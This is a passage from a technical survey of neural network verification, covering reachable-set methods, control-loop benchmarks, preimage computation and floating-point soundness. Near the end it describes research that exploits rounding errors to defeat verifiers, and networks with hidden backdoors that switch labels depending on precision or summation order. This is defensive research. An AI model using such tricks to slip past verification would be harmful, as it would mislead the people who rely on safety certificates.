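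The original AI2 uses zonotopes, which are less precise than general polytopes but easier to compute with. A zonotope is a star set in which each variable ranges freely between −1 and 1. This makes it symmetric about its centre, so any zonotope that contains the triangle also contains points the network can't produce. But its largest value in any direction can be computed without a linear program, by adding the absolute values of the generators' components in that direction to the value at the centre.

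Later zonotope tools such as DeepZ skip the cutting and joining. They replace an unstable ReLU with a band between two parallel lines:

h = λ·z + μ + μ·β, with λ = u/(u − l), μ = −u·l / (2(u − l)) and β between −1 and 1.

Each unstable neuron has its own β, which adds one generator. In the small network l = −2 and u = 2, so λ and μ are both ½:

h1 = (x1 + x2)/2 + ½ + β1/2,
h2 = (x1 − x2)/2 + ½ + β2/2.

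In the sum, x2 cancels:

y = x1 + 1 + β1/2 + β2/2.

The centre is 1 and the other terms can add or subtract at most 1 + ½ + ½ = 2, so y lies in [−1, 3]. Interval arithmetic gave [0, 4], which is just as wide. The zonotope's upper limit is 3 rather than 4 because it keeps the relation between the two neurons, but its lower limit is −1 rather than 0 because the band's lower line allows negative outputs that ReLU never produces.

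A star set can use the triangle relaxation instead of the band, which gives [0, 3]. Computing its bounds requires solving linear programs, so a star set is slower than a zonotope.

Polynomial zonotopes replace the straight band with a curved one. Their generators can be multiplied by products and powers of the variables, so the sets can have curved sides and dents. Kochdumper, Schilling and colleagues (2022), in *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes*, approximate each unstable neuron by a quadratic and add an interval for the error. One of their formulas chooses the quadratic that touches zero with zero slope at l and equals u at u. On the small network this is (z + 2)²/8. ReLU lies below it by at most ½, so

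y = x1 + 1 + (x1² + x2²)/4 − e, with e between 0 and 1.

The range of this set is [−0.75, 2.5]. The formula works well here because l and u are equally far from zero. Kochdumper and colleagues warn that it becomes less accurate when one limit is much larger than the other.

The curved sets grow quickly because squaring turns p generators into p + p(p + 1)/2. A set that starts with five generators, one for each ACAS Xu input, would have 20 after one layer, 230 after two and 26,795 after three, before merging duplicates and without counting the error terms. The program therefore has to occasionally replace the set with a simpler, slightly larger one, or switch to straight bands in later layers.

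MaxSens divides the input box into a grid, passes each cell through the network with interval arithmetic, and returns the union of the resulting boxes. On the small network, a grid with k cells along each side gives [0, 2 + 2/k], so a single cell gives [0, 4] and a five-by-five grid gives [0, 2.4]. The number of boxes does not grow from layer to layer, and the method works for any activation function that never decreases. But the error inside each box builds up with depth, and a grid over n inputs has kⁿ cells, which is almost ten million for ten inputs with five cells per side.

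The following table compares the sets these methods give for the small network's hidden layer, without splitting the inputs:

| Method | Set for (h1, h2) | Area | Range of y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact pieces | triangle | 2 | [0, 2] |
| Star set with triangle relaxation | pentagon | 3.5 | [0, 3] |
| Intervals | square | 4 | [0, 4] |
| Polynomial zonotope | curved, with a dent | 4.25 | [−0.75, 2.5] |
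| Zonotope | octagon | 7 | [−1, 3] |

The zonotope has the largest area, but its upper limit on y is lower than the square's. Which set is better depends on the rule the user checks. Every true output lies in all five sets, so a tool can run several methods and keep the overlap of their sets.

### From a set to a verdict

A property holds if every piece of the computed set lies inside Y. When Y is defined by linear inequalities, the verifier checks this by finding the largest value of each inequality's left-hand side on each piece. It solves a linear program if the piece is a star set and uses a sum of absolute values if it is a zonotope.

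If an exact piece extends outside Y, the property is violated, and the linear program also returns a counterexample. The property may still hold when an over-approximation extends outside Y, because the part outside may contain no true outputs. In Liu and colleagues' published code, all the reachability methods share one inclusion test, which reports "violated" as soon as any piece extends outside Y. That result is reliable for ExactReach but can be a false alarm for AI2 and MaxSens.

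### Refining the set

Current tools start with a set that is quick to compute and do more work only if it fails to prove the property. nnenum, which also uses star sets, has several levels of over-approximation. If none of them proves the property, it splits the set on a neuron's sign and tries the over-approximations again on each half. It computes exact pieces only where the over-approximations fail, and it remains complete for ReLU networks.

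NNV's first approximation is usually a relaxed star set. Before computing a tighter approximation, it uses zonotopes to identify neurons that cannot change sign, so it has fewer linear programs to solve. Kaulen and colleagues report that NNV normally leaves exact analysis until last but may go straight to it on simple benchmarks.

CORA removes inputs that it has already shown to be safe. The method, described in *Out of the Shadows* (Koller, Ladner and Althoff, 2025), works because a zonotope's original input variables still appear in the formula for the output. For the rule "y stays below 2.5", CORA uses the output formula y = x1 + 1 + β1/2 + β2/2 to keep only the inputs with x1 of at least 0.5, the same cut that Clip-and-Verify makes from linear bounds. A new zonotope for the remaining inputs proves the property.

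When refinement is not enough, CORA splits the problem and refines each part. The table shows the effect of refinement on two competition benchmarks. The counts and times cover only problems that both versions solved:

| Benchmark and measure | Without refinement | With refinement |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, average subproblems | 1,611 | 652 |
| ACAS Xu, longest time | 32.5 s | 15.1 s |
| safeNLP, average subproblems | 4,402 | 1,529 |
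| safeNLP, longest time | 19.9 s | 12.4 s |
| safeNLP, problems settled | 80.8% | 89.2% |

Refinement made individual steps slower, up to 303 milliseconds instead of 119 on ACAS Xu, but reduced the total time because there were fewer subproblems. CORA settled 185 of the 186 ACAS Xu queries with or without refinement.

CORA also uses the zonotope to find counterexamples. It finds the values of the variables where the output set reaches furthest into the unsafe region, computes the matching input, and runs the network on it. Within the first 50 steps, this method found 647 violations on safeNLP, compared with 257 for a simple gradient attack.

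This kind of refinement no longer produces a set containing every reachable output. Koller and colleagues point out that after CORA discards safe inputs, the remaining set contains only the outputs that might break the rule being checked. CORA and nnenum use reachability methods, but in the competition they answer yes-or-no questions, and a new rule requires a new run. A user who wants a tighter set for all later rules has to split X and keep the results for every part, including parts that could be discarded when checking a single rule.

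### Polynomial zonotopes in practice

Kochdumper and colleagues compared enclosures for random networks with two inputs, two outputs and 50 hidden neurons. In their plots, polynomial zonotopes follow the dents in the true set, while zonotopes and star sets fill them in. On five ACAS Xu queries, polynomial zonotopes combined with input splitting took between 0.16 and 0.43 seconds, but nnenum was faster on four of the five. The polynomial zonotope program used quadratic approximations only in the first two hidden layers and linear bounds after that, which suggests that curved sets take too much computation to use throughout even a six-layer network.

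The extra precision matters more when the same uncertain quantity enters the network in many places. Abu-Haeyeh, Ladner and colleagues (2026) studied analog neural networks, in which a physical circuit carries out the computation and small manufacturing differences change the weights. Most of the change comes from two properties of the transistors, which affect every weight. A polynomial zonotope can use the same two variables in every layer, whereas separate ranges for the weights would include combinations of weights that no single chip could have.

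Enclosing the outputs for one input took 1 to 10 seconds on a home computer, while simulating 1,000 circuits took 14 minutes to 23 hours on a workstation. The enclosures contained between 97.8% and 99.5% of the simulated outputs. They missed the rest because the researchers allowed each property to vary by only three standard deviations, and a few simulated circuits fell outside that range.

The method was fast, but it could not always prove that a classification was safe from manufacturing variation. Without such variation, a small convolutional network classified 93 of 100 digits correctly. The method could verify 81 of those when the chip's properties varied by one standard deviation, but only 28 when they varied by three. These counts do not show whether verification failed because some chips would misclassify the remaining digits or because the computed set was too large.

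### Conformal reachable sets

For very large networks, computing even a loose over-approximation may take too much time or memory. NNV therefore offers a mode based on conformal prediction, a statistical method that builds a set from samples. This mode works for any architecture because it only requires running the network, but Ladner and colleagues note that it can provide "only probabilistic guarantees".

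On the small network, the simplest version draws 8,000 inputs at random from the square, runs the network on each, and takes the second-largest output as the upper limit on y. If this limit is too low for more than 0.1% of the inputs in the square, then at most one of the 8,000 samples landed among those inputs, which has only about a 0.3% chance of happening. The sampling therefore gives about 99.7% confidence that the limit holds for at least 99.9% of inputs.

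In general, for m samples sorted by size, a limit at the ℓ-th smallest and an allowed miss rate ε,

Pr[ Pr[new output is within the limit] > 1 − ε ] > 1 − B,

where B is the probability that a beta distribution with parameters ℓ and m + 1 − ℓ gives a value of at most 1 − ε. The outer probability concerns the samples already drawn, and the inner one concerns a new input.

Such a set can leave out reachable outputs. On the small network, the interval [0, 1.996] contains the outputs of 99.9% of the square, so it satisfies the guarantee. It would make "y stays below 1.998" appear to hold, but the input (1, 0) gives y = 2, and an attacker who controls the input could choose that point or another exception.

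The guarantee also depends on how the user samples. If every sample came from the left half of the square, no output would exceed 1. The resulting limit would hold for new inputs drawn the same way, but not necessarily for inputs from the right half.

With many outputs, this simple version produces a box that can be very loose. Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space*, build a better-fitting set for networks that label every pixel of an image:

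1. Run the network on 4,000 sampled inputs and take the convex hull of the outputs.
2. Run it on another 8,000, move each output to the nearest point of the hull, and record the error.
3. Use the errors to choose a box that contains a new error with the required probability.
4. Enlarge the hull by that box.

The errors are usually much smaller than the outputs, so the box adds less slack than one built directly from the outputs. The program first compresses the outputs to their main directions of variation to make the second step manageable. An earlier version replaced the hull with a small ReLU network and used NNV to compute that network's reachable set. NNV ran out of time or memory even on the small network with the larger perturbations in the new experiments.

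The new method produced sets with 99.9% coverage and 99.7% confidence for three networks:

| Images | Parameters | Pixels labelled | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung X-rays | 14.8 million | 512 × 512 | 5.6 min |
| Retinal scans | 5.5 million | 304 × 304 | 9.8 min |
| Street scenes | 12.5 million | 720 × 960 | 18.3 min |

The coverage applies to the whole output at once, whereas certifying each pixel separately would require adding up hundreds of thousands of small failure probabilities. On a fourth network, with 66 million parameters, the researchers used the simple box and accepted 99% coverage. The computation took 3.5 minutes.

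Conformal sets, like randomized smoothing, rely on samples. They describe the original network rather than a smoothed one, but they can miss some inputs, whereas a smoothing certificate covers every perturbation within its radius. Taking more samples reduces the share of inputs that a conformal set may miss. Lowering that share from 0.1% to one in a million, with the same confidence, takes about eight million samples instead of 8,000. If the running time grew in proportion, analyzing the street-scene network would take nearly 13 days.

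## Reachable sets in control loops, and tracing outputs back to inputs

When a network steers a vehicle, each output changes the vehicle's position and speed, which the network then reads as its next input. So one yes-or-no query about the network can't prove that the vehicle stays safe. At each step, the verifier needs the whole set of states that the vehicle can reach, because that set is the input set for the next step.

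### One step of the loop

Control engineers call the vehicle, or whatever else the network controls, the plant. Starting from a set of states, a verifier does three things:

1. It computes the set of commands that the network can give in those states.
2. It applies the plant's equations of motion to the states and commands.
3. It encloses the result in a new set of states, where the next step begins.

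*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) treats the network and the system it controls as one computation, bounds the outputs, and repeats this at each step. The resulting sequence of sets is called a forward reachable tube. If no set in the tube intersects an unsafe region, the controlled system cannot be in that region at any of the computed steps.

Suppose the small network drives a cart towards a target. Let x1 be the cart's position relative to the target and fix x2 at 0, so that y = 2·ReLU(x1). The cart moves towards the target at speed y for 0.25 seconds, which takes it to

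x1 − 0.25·y.

If the cart starts between 0.5 and 1, then y = 2·x1 and its distance halves at every step. A verifier that keeps only separate ranges for x1 and y gets a much worse result. In the first step, it combines position 0.5 with speed 2 and computes a new position of 0, although the speed at 0.5 is only 1.

| Step | True positions | With separate ranges |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | [0.5, 1] | [0.5, 1] |
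| 1 | [0.25, 0.5] | [0, 0.75] |
| 2 | [0.125, 0.25] | [−0.375, 0.75] |
| 3 | [0.0625, 0.125] | [−0.75, 0.75] |

By the third step, the separate ranges include a 0.75 overshoot of the target that never happens. Substituting y = 2·x1 before taking bounds removes the error. For larger networks, a verifier can substitute linear bounds on the command, which keep much of the dependence between state and control.

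Replacing each new set with a box adds another error, called wrapping error. If the plant rotates a square of states by 45 degrees per step, the smallest upright box around the rotated square has twice the square's area. After eight steps the true square is back where it started, but the box has grown to 256 times its original area.

In *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026) distinguish two ways of computing reachable sets over several steps. Concrete analysis computes a box around the reachable states at each step and starts the next step from that box. Symbolic analysis solves for several steps at once, which preserves the relation between earlier and later states but makes each problem larger. They often combine the two, for example by covering 15 steps with one symbolic run of ten steps and another of five.

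### Adaptive cruise control

ARCH-COMP is a yearly competition for tools that verify control systems. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the competition's category for neural network controllers, in which four tools attempted 12 benchmarks. The organisers do not rank the tools.

In the cruise control benchmark, a network with five layers of 20 neurons sets the acceleration of a car that is following another. The lead car suddenly brakes. For the next five seconds, the following car must satisfy

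distance ≥ 10 + 1.4 · (its own speed).

In metres and metres per second, the initial ranges are:

| Car | Position | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Lead | 90 to 110 | 32 to 32.2 |
| Following | 10 to 11 | 30 to 30.2 |

The distance therefore starts between 79 and 100 metres, and the rule requires about 52. Every 0.1 seconds the network reads the car's speed, the distance and the relative speed, along with a target speed of 30 and the time gap of 1.4 seconds. Its command then stays fixed until the next reading.

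In the first step, a tool passes speeds from 30 to 30.2, distances from 79 to 100 and relative speeds from 1.8 to 2.2 through the network to find the possible commands. It then encloses the motion of both cars over the next 0.1 seconds, using the equation

rate of change of acceleration = −2·acceleration + 2·command − 0.0001·speed².

The lead car's command is −2 throughout. After 50 steps, the tool has computed one tube for the distance and another for the required distance. The property holds if the distance tube stays above the required-distance tube.

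All four tools proved the property, in 0.12 to 3.2 seconds. The property is easy to satisfy, though, because a following car that held its speed at 30.2 would still be about 67 metres behind after five seconds. The proof therefore rules out dangerous acceleration, but it doesn't show that the network brakes well.

### Results across the 12 benchmarks

CORA uses polynomial zonotopes throughout. CROWN-Reach bounds the network with linear functions, and JuliaReach uses zonotopes. Both tools enclose the plant's motion with Taylor models, which are polynomials with an error interval. immrax uses intervals or polytopes.

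The entries below are times in seconds. Each tool proved the property unless the entry shows otherwise, and a dash means the tool reported no result.

| Benchmark | CORA | CROWN-Reach | immrax | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.12 | 0.49 |
| TORA (cart on a spring), stay in a box | 9.0 | 2.9 | – | 66 |
| TORA, reach a goal, two controllers | 2.4; 4.7 | 5.9; 7.1 | 0.04; 0.04 | 0.12; 0.15 |
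| Unicycle | 8.0 | 10.5 | – | 7.1 |
| Vertical collision avoidance | 3 proved, 5 violated; under 0.3 each | 3 proved, 5 violated; under 0.4 each | – | 2 proved, 2 violated; under 0.03 each |
| Single pendulum | 4.1 | 0.65 | violated; 0.03 | 4.1 |
| Double pendulum, "less robust" controller | unknown; 5.6 | 67 | – | 825 |
| Double pendulum, "more robust" controller | violated; 5.6 | violated; 1.2 | – | violated; 0.39 |
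| Airplane | violated; 6.8 | violated; 6.1 | – | violated; 1.9 |
| Attitude control | 5.2 | 3.2 | unclear; 0.92 | 7.2 |
| Quadrotor | 33 | 3,466 | – | unknown; 9.5 |
| Spacecraft docking | unknown; 95 | – | – | unknown; 7.5 |
| Navigation, standard training | 412 | 135 | – | unknown |
| Navigation, set-based training | 2.3 | 22 | 33 | 7.6 |
| Cart-pole | 227, smaller initial set | unknown; 6.5 | – | – |

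immrax assumes that the network updates its command continuously instead of at fixed intervals, so its pendulum verdict concerns a different system. Its attitude result is unclear because the competition report's table marks the property as violated while the text says immrax proved it.

No tool proved the docking or cart-pole property for the full initial set. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the docking difficulty to a nonlinear speed limit that depends on the spacecraft's distance from the other craft. The cart-pole controller acts every 0.02 seconds for ten seconds, so errors can build up over 500 steps. CORA's proof covers 40% of the initial range in each of four dimensions, or 2.6% of the volume.

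Splitting the initial set helps but can take a long time. CROWN-Reach divided the quadrotor's initial set into 1,024 parts and took almost an hour. How the controller is trained can matter more than the choice of tool. On the navigation task, CORA took 412 seconds for a controller with standard training and 2.3 seconds for one trained on sets of states.

These controllers have at most a thousand neurons, far fewer than many networks that tools verify in isolation. The verdicts barely changed from the previous year, when *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) listed the same four tools plus NNV.

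### Confirming a simulated violation

An over-approximated reachable set can overlap an unsafe region even if the system never enters it, so tools look for violations separately. CORA first simulates random runs. Numerical error could make a simulated run cross a boundary that the real plant never crosses. When a run violates the safety requirement, CORA recomputes it using sets that enclose the true motion from the same starting state. If the whole enclosure lies outside the safe region at some moment, the violation is real.

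JuliaReach proves violations from a chosen starting point. For the airplane, it started from the highest value in every dimension and proved a violation within seven control periods. CROWN-Reach instead finds violations by simulation. A counterexample for an isolated network doesn't need such a proof, because running the network doesn't involve solving equations of motion.

### Branch and bound inside the loop

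CROWN-Reach splits the initial set. *Closing the Loop*, by Akinwande and colleagues, introduces CLIPPER, which can also split states that the plant reaches later. CLIPPER combines all the time steps into one computation, with a copy of the controller at each step and linear bounds in place of the plant's nonlinear equations. When the final bounds are too loose, it can split on a neuron's sign in any copy of the controller or divide the range of any state at any step. For example, dividing the range of a car's heading at step 15 tightens the bounds on every equation that uses that heading.

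With 96 cases in each run, allowing later splits made the final set 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller than splitting only the initial set, but took 15% to 25% longer.

The researchers tested CLIPPER on 12 problems from the 2025 competition, converted to discrete time. CLIPPER solved ten, CORA eight, immrax seven and CROWN-Reach four. For the four problems whose rules fail, "solved" means only that the tool computed a reachable set. CLIPPER reports its sets as boxes, which causes wrapping error when the states rotate. CORA was faster on the unicycle (13 seconds against 79) and on both navigation problems.

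These times are not comparable with those in the table above, because the conversion changes how the plants behave. In discrete time, the pendulum property and two TORA properties appear to fail, although tools proved them in continuous time.

### From outputs back to inputs

A verifier can also work backwards to find which inputs in a box lead to a given set of outputs. *PREMAP* (2024) calls these inputs the preimage of the output set. For the forbidden outputs, the preimage is the unsafe set. Forets and Schilling (2023), in *The inverse problem for neural networks*, compute preimages exactly, one layer at a time. For the small network and outputs of at least 1.5, the steps are:

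1. The last layer requires h1 + h2 ≥ 1.5.
2. An active neuron has z = h, while a neuron that outputs 0 could have received any z ≤ 0. This gives three cases: z1 + z2 ≥ 1.5 with both neurons active, z1 ≥ 1.5 with z2 ≤ 0, and z2 ≥ 1.5 with z1 ≤ 0.
3. Substituting the first layer's formulas turns each case into inequalities on x1 and x2.

Inside the square, these cases form the strip and triangles found earlier. The second step is the bottleneck in larger networks because each neuron can double the number of pieces.

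Linear bounds avoid this growth. *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (2025) uses them to compute an inner set that lies within the preimage and an outer set that contains it. On the square, the bounds are 2·x1 ≤ y ≤ x1 + 2. The lower bound is at least 1.5 where x1 ≥ 0.75, so the inner set covers 12.5% of the square. The upper bound is at least 1.5 where x1 ≥ −0.5, so the outer set covers 75%. The preimage itself covers 14.1%.

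*Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages* (Kotha, Brix and colleagues, 2023) tightens the outer set by splitting the input box and taking the union of the results. If the verifier cuts the square at x1 = 0, the upper bound on the left half never reaches 1.5. On the right half, the bound becomes (4·x1 + 4)/3, which is at least 1.5 only where x1 ≥ 0.125. The outer set therefore shrinks to 44% of the square.

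### Backward reachable sets in a loop

In a control loop, a backward reachable set contains the states from which the plant reaches a chosen region. When there are disturbances such as wind, one version of the set contains the states from which the plant may reach the region, and another contains only those from which it is certain to. Suppose the region is [0, 0.3] and wind can shift the cart by up to 0.1 in either direction at each step. The cart may land in the region after one step from any state in [−0.1, 0.8], but it is certain to land there only from states in [0.2, 0.4].

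If the region is unsafe, the verifier uses the larger set and can over-approximate it. For a goal region, it must under-approximate the smaller set, because an over-approximation could include states from which the cart might miss the goal.

For the larger set, Akinwande and colleagues use mixed-integer programs to find the lowest and highest possible value of each coordinate, which gives a box. The first box is loose because the search covers the whole operating range, so they search again within that box, and repeat. On the attitude control benchmark, this reduced the box's volume by a factor of about 200.

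FABRIC computes forward from the initial states and backward from the goal or unsafe states, then compares the sets where they meet. On a 50-step unicycle problem with 47 forward steps, proving that the car reaches its goal and avoids unsafe states took 573 seconds in total, compared with 1,303 for forward analysis alone. On attitude control, the combined analysis was slower, taking 12,366 seconds compared with 6,980 for forward analysis alone. Backward steps take more computation than forward ones, and the two properties need separate backward runs.

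Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks*, derive forward and backward reachable sets from a single set of state pairs. Recurrent networks carry memory from one step to the next. Each pair contains a starting state and the state it leads to at step t. Restricting the first member of each pair to the initial set gives the forward reachable set, and restricting the second to a target region gives the backward one. Each unstable neuron treated exactly adds a binary variable, so users can limit how many neurons are treated this way. The method relaxes the neurons whose triangle relaxations have the smallest area, −l·u/2, where l and u are the lower and upper bounds on the neuron's input.

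### Counting and listing unsafe inputs

With a map of the unsafe regions instead of a single counterexample, an engineer can block the network's commands throughout those regions.

To compute an exact violation rate, Marzari and colleagues call a complete verifier twice on each box. One call looks for an input that breaks the rule, and the other looks for one that obeys it. If both calls find one, the procedure halves the box and repeats. Otherwise the box is entirely safe or entirely unsafe. For "y stays below 1.5", a few cuts settle the left half of the square and the strip where x1 ≥ 0.75. But no finite number of boxes can match the triangles' slanted edges, so the procedure finishes only if the inputs are restricted to a grid of points.

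Counting is #P-complete, and running times grow quickly even for small networks. Exact counting took more than three hours for a network with two inputs and two hidden layers of 32 neurons, and it didn't finish in 24 hours with five inputs.

Their faster method, CountingProVe, estimates the rate by sampling. It cuts the box so that about half of the sampled violations fall on each side, keeps one side at random, and repeats until it can count the violations exactly. It then scales the count back up and reduces it slightly. The result exceeds the true rate with probability at most 2^(−β), where β controls the reduction. With the researchers' β = 0.02, one run guarantees almost nothing. But the smallest result of 350 runs is too high only if every run is, which happens with probability at most 2⁻⁷, or 0.8%. Counting safe inputs in the same way gives an upper limit on the violation rate. Marzari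 and colleagues claim at least 99% confidence for the whole interval, but their argument guarantees 99.2% for each end and therefore only 98.4% for both.

They applied CountingProVe to an ACAS Xu property that 34 of the 45 networks violate. It took about four hours per network:

| Network | Violation rate |
|---|---|
| 2.1 | 0.45% to 5.01% |
| 2.3 | 1.23% to 4.21% |
| 2.4 | 0.74% to 3.43% |
| 2.5 | 1.67% to 4.10% |
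| 2.7 | 2.35% to 5.22% |

These ranges show that violations are not isolated points. However, they all overlap, so they can't identify the safest network.

Methods that list regions can also use either samples or proofs. ε-ProVe, also by Marzari and colleagues, labels boxes from samples and limits the share of each "safe" box that may be unsafe. For 1,000 boxes, a limit of 0.1% with 99% confidence requires about 11,500 samples at each iteration. In VERAPAK, the verifier described in *Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine* (2026), a region is "unsafe" if it contains even one counterexample, so the total size of these regions can greatly overstate the violation rate.

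Regions that are entirely safe or entirely unsafe give firm limits on the probability of failure. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, use samples to locate the boundary between safe and unsafe inputs, then search for such regions on either side. If inputs to the small network are spread evenly over the square, "y stays below 1.5" holds with a probability of at least 50%, because the left half is entirely safe. The unsafe strip means the probability is at most 87.5%. The true value is 85.9%, and dividing the undecided part further would narrow the range.

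## Checking the answers a verifier gives

Verifiers are large, complicated programs, and they contain bugs. Someone who relies on a verifier's answer, such as a regulator or a customer, may want to check it independently. How much they can check depends on the kind of answer.

### What an outsider can check

Checking a counterexample takes one run of the network, however the verifier found it, while checking an answer that the property holds requires a proof. Checking an exact robustness radius requires both an input at that distance that violates the property and a proof that no closer input does. Checking an enclosure of the reachable set requires a proof for every layer, because one wrong bound in an early layer can invalidate everything computed from it.

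| Answer for the small network | Quick check | What still needs a proof |
|---|---|---|
| "y stays below 1.5" is violated | (1, 0) gives y = 2 | nothing |
| "y stays below 2.5" holds | none | no input in the square gives 2.5 or more |
| The ℓ∞ radius from the origin for "below 1.5" is 0.75 | (0.75, 0) gives y = 1.5 | no closer input gives 1.5 or more |
| All outputs lie in [0, 4] | none | the limits on h1, h2 and y |
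| The reachable set is exactly [0, 2] | (0, 0) and (1, 0) give the two ends | no output lies outside |

Running the network on random inputs can show that an enclosure is wrong, since a single output outside it is enough, but it can't prove that the enclosure is right. The verifier ACT checks its own bounds this way, comparing them with sampled runs of the network.

### How rounding changes a network

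Even running a network once is less simple than it sounds, because computers round. They store most numbers in floating-point formats, which keep a fixed number of digits. The common 32-bit format, single precision, keeps 24 binary digits. Just above 2²⁴, or 16,777,216, it can represent only every second whole number. A computer that works from left to right in single precision therefore gets

2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ = 0,

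because 2²⁴ + 1 rounds back to 2²⁴. In double precision, which keeps 53 binary digits, the answer is 1. It is also 1 in single precision if the computer subtracts first, as in 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1.

Suppose someone adds the constant

c = 1 − (2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴)

to the small network's output. In exact arithmetic c is 0, so the output still never exceeds 2 on the square, and "y stays below 2.5" holds. In single precision c is 1, and the input (1, 0) gives 3. The proof is correct, but the computer runs a different function from the one in the proof.

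Real networks add up long lists of products, and the order of addition depends on the processor, the software library and how many inputs the computer handles at once. On some systems, the order changes between runs. Rounding can also affect the verifier's own calculations, so a computed bound may be slightly too tight even for the network computed in exact arithmetic.

### Networks and images that exploit rounding

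Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, turned these small errors into an attack on the verifier MIPVerify. For a trained image classifier that they did not alter, they proceeded as follows:

1. Darken an image until MIPVerify can only just prove it robust.
2. Use the verifier to find the image in the norm ball where the correct class has its smallest lead.
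3. Change that image at random by tiny amounts, about 0.0000002 per pixel, until the running network misclassifies it.

The result is a misclassified image inside a ball that MIPVerify had verified as safe. Jia and Rinard tried five ways of computing the same convolution layers in PyTorch, a standard machine learning library. Each had its own rounding errors and needed its own adversarial images. They also got a wrong answer from CROWN, but had to design the network and its weights themselves to do so. The attack shows that a proof can fail in practice, but not how often, because they chose starting images as close as possible to the verifier's limit.

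Szász and colleagues went further and built networks that behave differently on different computers. They call a verifier theoretically sound if its bounds contain the exact output, and practically sound if they contain every output that the deployed network can produce. To test for practical soundness, they added to a digit classifier a "detector" neuron that works like the constant c and a backdoor that changes the predicted label when the detector responds. Of their five networks, two detect the precision and three detect the order of addition.

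The networks classified 98.11% of test images correctly when the backdoor was inactive and 0.11% when it was active. One of these networks, run with the Flux library on an ordinary processor, fell from 98.11% to 0.11% accuracy when the computer processed ten images at a time instead of one.

The researchers then ran eight verifiers in ten configurations on the first 100 test images. The verifiers were MIPVerify, MN-BaB, β-CROWN, GCP-CROWN, DeepPoly, RefinePoly, DeepZ and RefineZono. A configuration missed a backdoor if it declared any of the images robust.

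| What the backdoor detects | Environments that activated it | Configurations that missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | single or double, by design | 10 of 10 |
| Order of addition, easy version | 5 of 8 | 0 of 10 |
| Order of addition, harder version | 1 of 8 | 6 of 10 |
| Order of addition, hardest version | 0 of 8 | 10 of 10 |

The precision result is the most worrying, because switching between single and double precision is routine. The hardest order-based backdoor is a weaker case, because none of the tested environments activated it. Szász and colleagues argue that a verifier should still catch it, because users rarely know every order in which their system might add numbers. They gave the verifiers no information about the environment in which the networks would run. They accept that bounds can be practically sound if that environment is deterministic and the verifier follows its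 exact precision, rounding and order.

Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, also tested a certifier on ordinary networks, whose weights no attacker controls. The certifier compares the lead between class scores with a Lipschitz constant. It is formally verified and computes in exact fractions, so it makes no rounding errors of its own. On three normally trained image classifiers, Murray could construct false certificates only for radii of about 0.000002 or less. At the usual radii of 0.141 to 0.3, an attack found no misclassified image near any certified test image.

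Murray then added a bias of one million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of the digit classifier, and cancelled it in the output layer. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of the 10,000 test images. For 24 of those, the attack found an image within the certified radius that the running network classified differently. The same change produced at least 204 false certificates on a clothing classifier and 370 on a CIFAR-10 classifier. Rounding therefore seems to be a serious risk mainly when the network comes from an untrusted source.

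### Bounds that allow for rounding

The standard protection is outward rounding. When a verifier can't represent a limit exactly, it rounds lower limits down and upper limits up. In single precision, 2²⁴ + 1 becomes the interval [2²⁴, 2²⁴ + 2], and subtracting 2²⁴ gives [0, 2], which contains both the exact answer, 1, and the rounded one, 0.

But if the verifier subtracts first, no step needs rounding and it gets [1, 1]. A computer that adds first would output 0, which lies outside that interval. Outward rounding always covers the exact result, but it covers the rounded result only for the order the verifier used. This explains why every configuration caught the easy backdoor, whose wrong output lies inside the bounds for the usual left-to-right order. Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the worst order for a long sum is NP-hard.

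Murray avoids the search for a worst order by bounding the total rounding error. The bound holds for any order of addition, as long as each operation rounds in the standard way. His certificate requires

computed lead − L·ε − (E₁ + E₂) > 0,

where L is the Lipschitz constant of the exact network's lead and ε is the radius. E₁ is the largest possible rounding error in the lead at the reference input, and E₂ is the largest anywhere in the ball. Both are necessary because the argument has three steps. It goes from the computed lead to the exact lead at the reference input, then to the exact lead at a nearby input, and then back to what the computer would get there. The Lipschitz constant only covers the middle step, since rounding can make the output jump however close two inputs are.

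The small network has a margin of 1.5 at the origin and a Lipschitz constant of 2. If E₁ and E₂ totaled 0.001, the certified radius would fall from 0.75 to 0.7495. The radius shrinks more in deep networks, because the error bounds grow from layer to layer. The table gives the percentage of test inputs that Murray's program certified in single precision. For the last column, the program also ran the network in double precision to measure part of the error instead of using a worst-case bound for it.

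| Task | Ignoring rounding | Worst-case rounding | With measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST) | 95.7 | 95.5 | 95.7 |
| Clothing (Fashion MNIST) | 83.7 | 82.2 | 83.0 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 46.1 | 18.9 | 33.0 |
| Particle physics (HIGGS) | 82.9 | 76.8 | 81.6 |
| Characters, 62 classes | 86.2 | 85.0 | 85.7 |
| Characters, 47 classes | 77.8 | 74.1 | 76.2 |

Each certificate took a few milliseconds, and the program rejected all the false certificates described above. In 16-bit arithmetic it certified nothing. Murray compared the program with GPUPoly, a verifier that uses outward rounding on a graphics processor. In its standard single-precision mode, GPUPoly proved almost nothing on four of the five image classifiers, because its allowance for rounding error was so large.

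PyRAT's developers claim that this competition tool is floating-point sound when it runs on an ordinary processor, but they do not claim this for the graphics processors they use for large networks. Jia and Rinard mention another option, deploying networks that compute with whole numbers, where the order of addition makes no difference.

### Verifying the code

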